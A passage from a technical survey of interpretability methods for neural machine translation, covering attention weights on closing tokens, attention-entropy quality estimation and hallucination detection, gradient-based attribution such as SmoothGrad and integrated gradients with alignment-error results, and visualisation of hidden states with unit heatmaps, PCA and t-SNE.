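A vector's length also leaves out its direction. A source word may add a long vector that doesn't affect the choice between two candidates, and the lengths, like the attention weights, are the same for *votre* and *ton*. Analysts should also be careful about which target word the lengths relate to. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the second layer had the longest contributions on average and gave the best links for the word already written, but its links for the word about to be written had an alignment error rate (AER) of 83.0%.

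### Does the weight on closing tokens follow the influence of the target prefix?

If heavy attention to a closing token reduces the source's influence, the output words predicted with such attention should depend more on the target prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this by adding noise to the source and the target prefix separately.

They add a little random noise to the embedding of every source token, scaled to 1% of that embedding's length, and leave the target prefix alone. They run the model on N noisy copies and record the probability of one particular output word each time. The influence of the source on that word is the variance of these probabilities:

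C_S(y_t) = (1/N) Σ_n (P(y_t | y_<t, x̂ⁿ) − P̄)²

Here x̂ⁿ is the n-th noisy copy of the source, y_<t is the target prefix, and P̄ is the average probability over all the copies. They then keep the source fixed and add noise to the prefix, which gives C_T, the influence of the prefix. Suppose three runs with a noisy source give a word probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and three runs with a noisy prefix give 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. The variances are about 0.0067 and 0.000067. The first spread is ten times as wide, but its variance is a hundred times as large, so these scores exaggerate differences and analysts shouldn't read them as percentages.

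In the speech to the commissioner, the prefix had a large influence on *gentlemen*, which nearly always follows *ladies and*. It was also the main influence on *by*, after *begin*. The first piece of *Burtone* depended almost entirely on the source, but the later pieces also depended on the pieces before them. The researchers used gradients to find which earlier word mattered, and found *ladies* for *gentlemen*, *begin* for *by* and *thanking* for *for*. When the model predicted *gentlemen*, *by* and *for*, it put heavy attention weights on the closing tokens, and for words such as *gentlemen* the cross-attention output vector was short.

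This example matches what their account predicts, but it is only one sentence. Across the whole test set, they counted how often more than half of the attention for each kind of English word went to the closing tokens. This happened for 49.1% of adpositions (words like *of* and *by*), 33.9% of particles and 30.7% of subordinating conjunctions, all of which depend heavily on the words around them. It happened for only 6.8% of numbers, which a model can hardly predict from the prefix.

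The middle of the list fits less well. Nouns, at 24%, rank far above determiners such as *the* (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%). Ferrando and Costa-jussà regard determiners as fairly independent of context, but in the recurrent model of Moradi and colleagues, altering the attention weights changed determiners much less often than nouns. These results don't contradict each other, because the models are different. Nouns may also rank high because rare nouns are split into several pieces, and the last piece can often be predicted from the earlier ones. Part of speech is a rough substitute for measuring how much each word depends on the prefix.

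Ferrando and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022, on 1,000 sentences. They compared the attention weight on the end-of-sentence token with the residual connection's share of the cross-attention result. They found the two highly correlated in almost every layer, especially the last ones, and took this as proof that the closing tokens let the model skip the source.

Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If a token's value vector is nearly zero, putting more weight on it must shrink what the source adds and so increase the residual's share. The result confirms that attention to the full stop regulates how much the source adds within a layer. It does not establish where the predicted word came from, because by the fifth layer the residual also contains whatever the first four layers took from the source. The decoder can put all its fifth-layer attention on the full stop while predicting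 a word that translates something it picked up earlier. Later methods trace the shares of source and prefix through the whole network.

### Bad alignments as good explanations

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that cross-attention is well suited to explaining a translation model, and write in their paper's title that the weights "largely explain model predictions". They argue that if the model wrote *gentlemen* because of *ladies and*, a link from *gentlemen* to *Herren* or *Kollegen* would be misleading, even though an annotator would count a link to the full stop as an error. AER therefore penalises the attention weights for correctly reflecting how little the source mattered.

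That is a fair criticism of AER, and the near-zero value vectors are solid evidence about what the weights do. The claim about explaining predictions goes further than the evidence. An analyst needs the value vectors as well as the heatmap, because the heatmap doesn't show which token has the short vector, and that token can change when the same model is retrained. Even then, the weight on a closing token shows only how much of the source came through at one layer. The connection between *gentlemen* and *ladies* came from the gradients. The researchers also didn't change the weights to see whether the predicted words changed, which is the kind of test that cast doubt on attention as an explanation in recurrent models.

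Papi and colleagues ran a more recent check on speech models, using a test of importance that does change the input. They left out the first and last positions and adjusted the weights to limit the effect of sinks. The correlation between attention, averaged over heads and layers, and the importance of the input was 0.49 to 0.55 for speech translation between English and Italian, and up to 0.63 for speech recognition. The square of a correlation is the usual measure of how much variation two quantities have in common, and here it would be between 24% and 40%. Papi and colleagues instead treat the correlation itself as a share when they describe attention as capturing about half of the input's relevance, the claim behind their title.

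To test whether the encoder's mixing of information was the cause, they also blanked out its output vectors instead of the sound. The correlation rose, but to at most 0.75. So attention weights are an imperfect guide to the importance of even the vectors they directly multiply.

### Is spread-out attention a sign of a poor translation?

Developers would like to spot bad translations without a human translation to compare them with, and the model already computes attention weights when it translates. Intuitively, a model with low confidence in its translation should scatter its attention across the source words instead of concentrating it on one or two.

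Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, turned this into a score for recurrent models. Its main ingredient is the entropy of the weights for each target word:

H = −Σ_j α_j log α_j

Entropy is zero if one source position has all the weight and highest if all positions have equal weight. The score also includes the entropy for each source word. A third part penalises source words whose total weight over the translation is far from one. The model has probably skipped such a word or translated it several times.

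Volunteers then compared the output of two systems on 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. Where people preferred one translation, the score matched their choice in about 54% of cases into Latvian and 42% into English, compared with 50% for guessing. One free translation that people liked scored poorly because some of its words had no clear counterpart. The score was still of some use for filtering large amounts of machine-made training data, which improved translation quality by up to 2.22 BLEU.

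Rikters built the score into the 2018 debugging tool and reports the opposite failure, a high score for a sentence that was not translated. A system that should have translated "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" into Latvian copied the English instead. The attention for each word was focused sharply on the same word in the source, and the confidence score was 95%. Rikters added a penalty for copying, which lowered the score to 25%.

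*Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) compares three sizes of a pre-trained Transformer (mT5 in the text, T5 in the results table) on English-to-German translation. From the smallest to the largest, BLEU rose from 15.8 to 19.6 and average attention entropy fell from 0.320 to 0.273. Larger models usually translate better for many reasons, so a comparison of three models can't separate the effect of sharper attention from that of size. Mishra also plots entropy against METEOR, another measure of quality, and finds "no strong monotonic relationship", but gives no correlation coefficient. These results are very weak evidence that spread-out attention signals a poor translation.

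Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) had run a much stronger test earlier, in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*. Professional translators rated the output of Transformers for six language pairs, with 1,000 sentences per pair used for the comparison. More spread-out attention went with lower ratings, but the correlation was weak, from 0.09 for English–German to 0.38 for Romanian–English. The average log-probability that the model gave to its own words did better on every pair, at 0.21 to 0.65. Averaging that over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off gave 0.26 to 0.69. The best single attention head reached up to 0.64, far better than the average of all heads, but finding it requires the human ratings that the method was supposed to replace.

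Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens receive the weight. In the *Haus* example it is 0.50 (with natural logarithms), and it would still be 0.50 if *Haus* had the 0.8 and the full stop the 0.2. If low entropy is read as confidence, the model can therefore appear as confident when it produces a word without using the source as when it translates a source word.

This matters most for hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little or nothing to do with the source. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that attention in hallucinations often concentrates on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation and the end-of-sentence token. They use this concentration as a warning sign, and one of their detectors averages the attention weights over all the words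 of a translation and measures how far the result is from an even spread.

The two findings are compatible because they average different things. Take a source of four tokens and a translation of four words. If each word puts all its weight on a different token, entropy is zero at every step and each token gets a quarter of the total weight. If every word puts all its weight on the full stop, entropy is still zero at every step, but the full stop gets all the weight. Guerreiro and colleagues' distance from an even spread is 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Their detectors also compare the weights with those of good translations. On 3,415 human-annotated German-to-English translations, they outperformed all earlier detectors that relied only on the translation model.

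Even this result depends on which decoder layer is analysed. Guerreiro and colleagues used the last one. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, repeated the analysis for all six layers and found most of the useful signal in the four before the last. For the subtler kinds of hallucination, the last layer's scores tended to rank hallucinations as less suspect than correct translations.

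## What do gradients add, and when do they fail?

An attention weight shows how much one step of the computation drew on one position, but a source word can affect the output in other ways. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out that in a recurrent model with attention, a word also acts through the recurrent state and the memory cell. A gradient covers all these routes because the backward pass goes through every operation between the input and the probability of the chosen word. The same pass gives a gradient for each word of the target prefix.

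A gradient describes how the output would change if an input changed very slightly, but an analyst usually wants to know how much the word's presence affected the output. Because translation models are so nonlinear, the two can differ greatly, and most gradient methods for translation are designed to reduce that difference.

### Turning a gradient into one score per word

Let p be the probability of the chosen output word and x_j the embedding of source word j. The gradient g_j = ∂p/∂x_j has as many entries as the embedding, and each entry gives the rate at which p rises as the matching entry of the embedding rises. For a small change d to the embedding,

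p(x_j + d) ≈ p(x_j) + g_j · d

This treats the network as if it were linear near the actual input.

An attribution map needs one number per word, but the gradient for a word's embedding has several hundred entries. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses the absolute values of these entries. Averaging them gives one version of the gradient norm, and another version is the length of the gradient vector. The norm measures how sensitive p is to small changes in a word's embedding, but not whether the word as it stands makes the output more or less likely.

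Ding and colleagues derived a score with a sign. They treat the embedding lookup as a multiplication, as if each source word had a switch z_j, set to 1, and the network received z_j x_j. The derivative of p with respect to the switch is gradient times embedding:

∂p/∂z_j = g_j · x_j

The gradient score measures how p would change if the analyst scaled the word's embedding up or down slightly. With a score of 0.2, shrinking the embedding by 1% lowers p by about 0.002. If p were a linear function of the embedding, replacing the embedding with zeros would lower p by 0.2.

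The two scores can lead to different conclusions about a word. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.1, 0.3). The gradient has a length of 0.32, so p is quite sensitive to the word's embedding. But the dot product is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.1, so the word lowers p.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. One turns each dollar into $1.05 over ten years, and the other turns each dollar into $10. An investor who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000. The second investment has the larger gradient, so the next dollar should go there. But the first contributes $105,000 of the total, which the investor can calculate by multiplying its gradient by the amount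 invested.

### When the gradient is close to zero

The multiplication works for the investments because the final capital is a linear function of the two amounts. A probability can't be, since it has to stop at 1. Suppose a model gives an output word the probability

p = sigmoid(6a + b − 1)

where a and b stand for two source words and equal 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is missing. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With both words present, p is 0.998, and deleting a lowers it to 0.5. But the gradient for a is 6 × p × (1 − p), which is only 0.015, because p is so close to its ceiling that slightly more or less of a hardly matters. Researchers call this saturation.

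| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Fall in p when the input is deleted | 0.498 | 0.004 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from a = b = 0 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The gradient badly understates the effect of both words, but it still ranks a above b by six to one, so a word link based on it would be correct. The ranking goes wrong when one word's effect saturates inside the network and another's does not. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that equals x up to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x has raised the function from 0 to 1. If we add a second input y that contributes 0.1y, then at x = 2 and y = 1 the gradient ranks y first, even though deleting x lowers the output ten times as much as deleting y.

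Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar case in a trained network. Their simple recurrent classifier correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients highlighted only the clause about the plot. Given that clause alone, the network labelled it positive, so its label for the full sentence must have depended on "I hate the movie", which the gradients did not highlight. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, criticised the gradient method for assuming that the score is a linear combination of the inputs, and measured the effect of removing parts of the network's representation.

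### Averaging gradients over many inputs

A gradient can also be unreliable because it changes sharply from one point to the next. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed this for an image classifier. They altered a picture so little that a person could not see the change, and the network still classified it correctly. Along the way, the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the resulting gradients:

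SmoothGrad_j = (1/n) Σ_k g_j(x + noise_k)

This measures how p responds, on average, to small changes around the input. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye and found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps. They admit that a noisy map might accurately show what the network does, in which case smoothing would only make it look better.

SmoothGrad helps less with saturation. In the sigmoid example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to both inputs raises the average gradient for a from 0.015 to about 0.022, still far below the drop of 0.5 that deletion causes. The noisy copies are rarely far enough from the original to leave the flat part of the curve.

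Integrated gradients deal with saturation directly by covering the whole distance between an empty input x′ and the real one. For one entry i of the input, Sundararajan and colleagues define

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂p(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 (the empty input) to 1 (the real one). Adding up the entries of a word's embedding gives the score of the word. In the sigmoid example, the gradient for a is 1.5 when both inputs have reached one seventh of their real values, and has dropped to 0.015 at the end. The integral includes the steep part, so a receives 0.62 and b receives 0.10.

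These scores add up to 0.73, which equals the rise in p from the empty input (0.27) to the real one (0.998). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. The deletion scores in the table lack it, since they measure each word's absence while the other is still present, and they sum to only 0.50. Integrated gradients therefore divide the total change in p among the words, while deletion measures how much p would fall without one particular word.

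However, there is more than one way to divide a total among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a starting point of zero, integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because it is always the smaller input on the straight line between the two points. A method from economics that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They do prove that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

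For text, the empty input is usually a row of all-zero embeddings. Neither this input nor the points between it and the actual sentence resemble real sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. They applied the method to a large LSTM translation system and found that *und* in a German output depended mostly on "and", and *Morgen* mostly on "morning". In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral. They found 20 to 300 steps enough for most networks but used 100 to 1,000 for translation because the system was so nonlinear. At 300 steps, explaining a 20-word translation takes 6,000 backward passes, whereas a plain gradient takes 20.

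### Word links from gradients in three architectures

Ding and colleagues compared gradients with attention on word alignment. They used an LSTM model, a Transformer and a convolutional model, which builds each position's vector from a fixed window of neighbouring words. They trained the models on German, French and Romanian, each paired with English in both directions, using 1.9, 1.1 and 0.4 million sentence pairs respectively. For forced decoding, they had human alignment links for 508, 447 and 248 sentences. They took the Transformer's attention from the last layer and averaged it over the heads. For SmoothGrad, they used 30 copies of each input with noise added to the embeddings.

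The table gives the AER for German to English, with forced decoding first and free decoding second.

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 / 27.4 | 42.8 / 33.6 | 53.4 / 50.2 |
| Attention, averaged over noisy copies | 40.2 / 29.4 | 47.3 / 38.2 | 55.8 / 51.4 |
| Gradient norm | 39.0 / 29.3 | 41.0 / 34.1 | 51.1 / 49.9 |
| Gradient norm with SmoothGrad | 40.7 / 31.2 | 39.4 / 30.8 | 36.4 / 27.8 |
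| Gradient times embedding | 33.1 / 18.2 | 47.5 / 35.9 | 77.7 / 76.7 |
| Gradient times embedding with SmoothGrad | 27.3 / 13.7 | 31.4 / 20.5 | 36.4 / 26.6 |

Without smoothing, gradient times embedding beats attention only in the convolutional model. In the Transformer, its error under forced decoding is more than 24 points higher than attention's, and SmoothGrad lowers that error by 41 points. In one German sentence, the plain gradient gave *wir* a very low score for the English word *we*, but after smoothing *wir* had the highest score. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is so nonlinear almost everywhere that the gradient at a single point reveals very little about what a word contributes.

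The results for the other five directions follow the same pattern. Each cell shows the AER of attention first, then the AER of gradient times embedding with SmoothGrad.

| Direction | Convolutional, forced | LSTM, forced | Transformer, forced | Convolutional, free | LSTM, free | Transformer, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 40.1 → 33.0 | 47.5 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 43.0 | 24.2 → 14.2 | 34.6 → 21.9 | 53.0 → 31.0 |
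| English–French | 23.8 → 21.2 | 33.7 → 27.2 | 48.1 → 29.7 | 20.7 → 17.0 | 32.5 → 26.0 | 50.4 → 30.0 |
| French–English | 27.4 → 18.1 | 38.0 → 25.0 | 48.7 → 25.9 | 23.6 → 10.6 | 32.3 → 19.1 | 48.5 → 21.4 |
| Romanian–English | 40.9 → 32.4 | 47.1 → 40.4 | 51.6 → 41.2 | 32.5 → 21.4 | 36.5 → 32.6 | 44.9 → 30.0 |
| English–Romanian | 38.6 → 34.2 | 47.0 → 39.9 | 51.1 → 41.4 | 25.6 → 17.4 | 31.7 → 27.5 | 41.9 → 28.2 |

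SmoothGrad had a lower error rate in all 36 comparisons, by 2.6 to 27.1 points. When Ding and colleagues combined the links from both directions of a language pair, the convolutional model also had a lower error rate than fast-align on all three pairs (22.3% against 27.0% for German), but the Transformer had a higher one on all three. Using the last layer may have made the Transformer's attention look worse than necessary, but the 47.7% that Kobayashi and colleagues got from their best layer was still well above the 36.4% that Ding and colleagues got with SmoothGrad.

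Ding and colleagues chose the noise level using the Transformer on 30 sentences from the German–English test set. They kept the same setting everywhere else, so tuning on test sentences can't explain the gains in the other models. The Transformer's map stayed unreliable with too little noise, and the links became almost random with too much.

### Why smoothing attention does not help

Ding and colleagues also averaged attention over noisy copies, because such averaging might have improved any kind of map. Under forced decoding, the alignment error rate (AER) rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and direction, fell in three and stayed the same in one.

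A likely reason is that averaging cancels the plain gradient's fluctuations around a more informative mean, while attention errors are more systematic. A head that gives the full stop most of its weight will probably do so in all 30 noisy copies, so the average will too. Smoothing also can't make the weights depend on the output word, and the noise adds some blurring between neighbouring words.

The spread of the attention weights fits this account. Under forced decoding, the Transformer's attention was more concentrated than the convolutional model's, with an average entropy of 1.73 compared with 2.09, but it was often in the wrong place and gave much worse links.

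### What the sign adds

One German test sentence contains *nur* ("only"), which the English reference leaves untranslated. In the convolutional model, the gradient norm gave *nur* a high score for several English words, including *should*. Gradient times embedding gave it a large negative score for *should*. The German word strongly influenced that decision, but it made *should* less likely.

Ding and colleagues argue that signed scores give better links because people link a word only to the words it translates. Those words should raise its probability, and the gradient norm doesn't distinguish them from words that lower it. With SmoothGrad, the signed score had a lower AER than the gradient norm in all 24 comparisons on the convolutional and LSTM models, which supports their argument. On the Transformer, neither score was consistently better, and they tied at 36.4% for German to English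 under forced decoding. Without smoothing, the Transformer's signed score was far worse than its gradient norm, perhaps because a dot product sums positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so noise in the gradient can easily flip the score's sign.

The sign is useful for explaining a model's choice, whether or not it improves AER. "The model wrote *should* because of *nur*" and "the model wrote *should* in spite of *nur*" are opposite explanations, and the gradient norm is equally consistent with both.

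### Do better word links mean better explanations?

Ding and colleagues advise testing gradient methods on something other than alignment, partly because alignment errors are hard to trace. A wrong link can have three causes: the model never learned the correspondence, the method failed to recover it, or the correct link is ambiguous. AER combines all three, so it is hard to say how much of the Transformer's remaining 36.4% error comes from the gradient method.

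In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) tested saliency methods on language models, which predict the next word of a text without translating it. They used sentences such as "the consultant that loves the parents", where the next verb should be singular. They replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, so that other reasons for choosing a verb wouldn't affect the result. If the model predicts singular, a plausible saliency map should score *consultant* higher than *parents*, and if it wrongly predicts plural, *parents* should score higher.

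They also ran two checks on faithfulness. The first swaps the nouns for others of the same number or gender, which should leave the pattern of scores unchanged. The second compares the model's scores with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. Both rest on the assumption that the way the model decides stays the same after the swap or in the smaller model. The table shows the plausibility test and the swap test on the sentences about singular and plural verbs, both using gradient times embedding. For the swap test, it gives the correlation when the model predicted the correct number.

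| Method | LSTM, plausible maps | LSTM, correlation after swap | Transformer, plausible maps | Transformer, correlation after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 30% | 0.53 | 72% | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 95% | 0.48 | 90% | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 89% | 0.74 | 85% | 0.52 |

For the LSTM, SmoothGrad more than tripled the share of plausible maps but made the scores slightly less stable. Choosing a method by plausibility alone would therefore have meant choosing the less faithful one, at least by this measure of faithfulness. For the Transformer, SmoothGrad improved both plausibility and stability. It also gave the most consistent results when Ding and Koehn compared the 16-layer Transformer with a four-layer imitation, with correlations of about 0.57 to 0.69 across four sets of sentences, against 0.10 to 0.29 for the plain gradient.

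This gives some independent support to SmoothGrad's large gain on the translation Transformer and rather less to its gain on the LSTM. The evidence is indirect because these were not translation models. Ding and Koehn also varied the depth and width of their Transformers and found no stable trend in map quality, so they advise testing a method on the exact model it is meant to explain.

### Integrated gradients for whole translations

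He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, asked which source words matter most to a whole translation. They computed integrated gradients for every pair of source and output words, using all-zero embeddings as the empty input and 300 steps. They added up each source word's scores over all output words and converted the sums into shares with a softmax. The sum can hide a source word's influence, because a large positive score for one output word can be cancelled by a negative score for another.

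To test the ranking, they damaged the top-ranked words in each sentence, translated it again and measured the fall in BLEU. They deleted the words, replaced their embeddings with zeros, or substituted other words of the same part of speech. They compared the ranking with ones based on attention, word frequency, a random choice of content words, and a random choice of any words. In Chinese-to-English translation with a Transformer, integrated gradients caused the largest fall with all three kinds of damage. With five words damaged, BLEU was more than 4 points lower than with random words and around 1 point or more lower than with attention. Frequency and random content words did only slightly better than random words.

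The ranking also beat attention in a recurrent model for Chinese to English, and in Transformers for English to French, English to Japanese and the three reverse directions. Damaging five words lowered the Chinese-to-English Transformer's BLEU score by 55% and the recurrent model's by 64%. In these further tests, He and colleagues only replaced embeddings with zeros. Integrated gradients also starts its path from zero embeddings, so the test may favor the method. This can't fully explain the results, because the method also won in the first experiment when they deleted or substituted words. But the comparison with attention is less impressive than it looks, because they took the Transformer's attention from its last layer.

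They also compared integrated gradients with erasure, which replaces one word at a time with zeros and records the change in BLEU, so it needs a reference translation. Erasure was better at finding the single most important word, but integrated gradients were better at finding the top two or more. Ancona and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image classifiers. It arises because the two methods treat redundant words differently. If two words supply the same information, removing either one changes little, so erasure gives both a low score even though losing both would ruin the translation. Integrated gradients start with both words absent and divide the credit between them.

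A method that ranks source words well may not produce attribution maps that are useful for other purposes. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues used attribution maps to guide a second translation model, maps from integrated gradients helped less, and less consistently, than maps from attention.

### Finding words the model failed to translate

If a source word contributes almost nothing to the output, the model may have skipped it. He et al. had ten annotators mark the untranslated or only partly translated words in 500 Chinese sentences that the Transformer had translated into English. The annotators found 553, in 178 of the sentences. He et al. then flagged the words that ranked least important under each method and scored the flags with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if most flags are correct and few errors are missed.

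| Method | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% | Lowest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasure | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients were clearly the best of the three, but 0.342 is too low to rely on without a human check. Some source words rightly have no counterpart in the translation, and a low score doesn't show whether a word is one of these or one the model should have translated. A source word can also influence the output without being translated, as *nur* did.

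### Which words mattered in which languages

He and colleagues next compared each word class's share of the total importance with its share of the words. In the table, +10% means a class received a tenth more importance than its frequency alone would give it. The last row covers source words that correspond to two or more words in the translation.

| Source words | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | English–French | French–English | English–Japanese | Japanese–English |
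|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +6% | +8% | +4% | −3% | −8% | −12% |
| Verbs | −3% | −4% | −10% | −7% | −3% | −7% |
| Adjectives | −9% | +3% | −5% | −1% | −6% | −14% |
| Prepositions | −9% | −3% | +10% | +8% | +17% | not counted |
| Determiners | 0% | −7% | −1% | +2% | −8% | not counted |
| Punctuation | −4% | −11% | −9% | +11% | +25% | +34% |
| Translated by several words | +68% | +16% | +10% | +7% | +22% | +8% |

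Nouns mattered more than their frequency suggests in translation between Chinese and English, as did prepositions between English and French, and punctuation between English and Japanese. He et al. suggest, but didn't test, that punctuation marks off groups of words, which would help a model rearrange a sentence for Japanese word order. The full stop could also be important because the model puts unneeded attention on it, which has little to do with grammar, although that alone would not explain why Japanese differs from Chinese.

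They also conclude that these patterns depend on the language pair more than on the direction. That holds for Japanese and mostly for Chinese, but not for French, where punctuation and nouns both change sign when the direction is reversed. Many of the differences are only a few per cent, and the study doesn't report how much they would vary if the researchers retrained the models. The firmest result, in the last row, is that words with several counterparts were more important in all six directions and words with none were less important. Some of this comes from the method, because adding up a word's scores over the whole translation gives higher totals to words that help to produce more of it.

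### Choosing the right output for the gradient

All these methods also depend on which output the analyst differentiates. Yin and Neubig's examples suggested that the gradient of the difference between two candidates' scores can reveal evidence that the gradient of one candidate's score misses. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) later measured the size of that effect, although they were looking for useful attention heads rather than important words.

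Researchers studied large language models that translate a sentence using the sentences before it. To choose between German *er*, *sie* and *es* for English "it", such a model needs to find the noun that the pronoun refers to. The researchers forced one attention head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a relevant word, such as that noun, and recorded whether the model then chose the right pronoun more often. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model EuroLLM, they did this for every head and every relevant pair of words. They could then check the gradients of the attention weights against the list of heads that helped.

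Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the helpful attention heads at the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking heads by the gradient of the right pronoun's log-probability scored 0.005. Using the gradient of the difference between the right and wrong pronouns' probabilities scored 0.42, and ignoring examples in which the right pronoun was already ahead by a set margin raised this to 0.54. Over seven tests with four models, the version with the margin scored between 0.45 and 0.68. The log-probability gradient scored below 0.04 in six of those tests and 0.36 in the seventh.

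The gap probably arises because much of what makes *sie* likely, such as any sign that a pronoun should come next, also makes *er* likely. The gradient of one pronoun's probability reflects these shared cues as well as the evidence about gender. Subtracting the gradient for the other pronoun removes the effect of the shared cues.

Even the better gradient describes only the effect of a small change in attention, and moving 99% of a head's attention is a large one. Maka and colleagues therefore used the gradient ranking to pick the most promising heads, then tested those heads by altering their attention. This took less than 4% of the computation needed to test every head.

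## What can be learned from plots of hidden states?

Gradients score the input words but don't describe what the network computes between input and output, such as whether the encoder's states represent a verb's past tense. The decoder gets its information about the source sentence from these hidden states, so they are the natural place to look. But each state is a list of hundreds of numbers, which nobody can interpret by reading it. Researchers have therefore tried to display states in more readable forms: a heatmap of one of these numbers across a sentence, a two-dimensional map of many states, or a list of the states most similar to a given one.

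At best, a plot of a decoder state shows what information the model had at that point. It can't explain why the model scored *votre* higher than *ton*, because the state is the same for every candidate next word. It also doesn't show which words contributed to the state. Finding that out requires other methods.

### One unit over a sentence

The simplest plot shows a single number in the hidden state, which researchers call a unit or neuron. The analyst runs the encoder over a sentence, records the unit's value at every word, and colours each word by that value, usually red for positive and blue for negative. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) includes an example in which the colours vary with each word's position in the sentence.

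Choosing which unit to plot is the hard part, because most units show no obvious pattern. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) chose units without using grammatical annotations. They trained 15 recurrent models to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three more to copy English. Each model had 500 units in its top encoder layer. They expected useful units to appear in more than one model, so they ranked each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another model.

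To find out what a top-ranked unit tracks, they measured how much of its variation a given property explains. For position in the sentence, this share is

1 − (average variance among words at the same position) / (variance among all words)

For the top unit of an English-to-Spanish model, position explained 92% of the variance and the identity of the word explained 10%. For the third unit, position explained 0.7% and identity 94%. (The two shares can add up to more than 100% because words and positions are related. A full stop, for instance, nearly always comes last.)

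The activations of other units followed grammatical patterns. One unit was positive inside brackets and quotation marks and negative outside them. Another, in an English-to-Arabic model, was positive on present-tense verbs such as *recognizes* and negative on past-tense verbs such as *published*. It was also negative on *held*, so it did not depend only on the ending *-ed*. But it was weakly positive on the nouns *videos* and *punishments*, probably because they end in *-s*, and its F1 for detecting tense was only 0.56. The label "tense unit" is therefore approximate, and a heatmap of a few well-chosen sentences would make it look more accurate than it is.

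Heatmaps are good at revealing patterns that nobody thought to test for. For example, one unit reacted strongly to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere, apparently because numbered list items are common in United Nations documents.

### Many states on one map

A projection plots each whole hidden state, rather than a single unit, as a point in two or three dimensions, so that an analyst can see which states lie close together. It cannot preserve all the distances between states that have hundreds of dimensions, and the two common methods distort those distances differently.

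Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots each state by its coordinates along the two. States that are far apart on the plot are also far apart in the full space, but states that overlap on the plot may differ in the dimensions left out. The online guide *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* gives an example of ten clusters that are clearly separate in the full space but may be impossible to tell apart after PCA.

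The other method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. For each state x_i, it first converts the distances to all other states into shares that sum to one:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²)

The method sets the width σ_i separately for each state, so that every state has roughly the same number of neighbours with a noticeable share. The analyst chooses this number. The method then places the points on the map, computes shares in a similar way from the distances there, and moves the points until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible.

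Because the width adapts to how crowded a region is, tight and loose clusters appear about the same size. The gaps between clusters are unreliable too. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, since the constant cancels in the formula. Suppose a state has a squared distance of 1 to a state in its own cluster and 9 to a state in another, so the second is three times as far away. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, so the second is only 4% further away, yet t-SNE produces the same maps from both sets of distances. They also prove that any clearly clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters, and that t-SNE cannot show one point very far from all the others.

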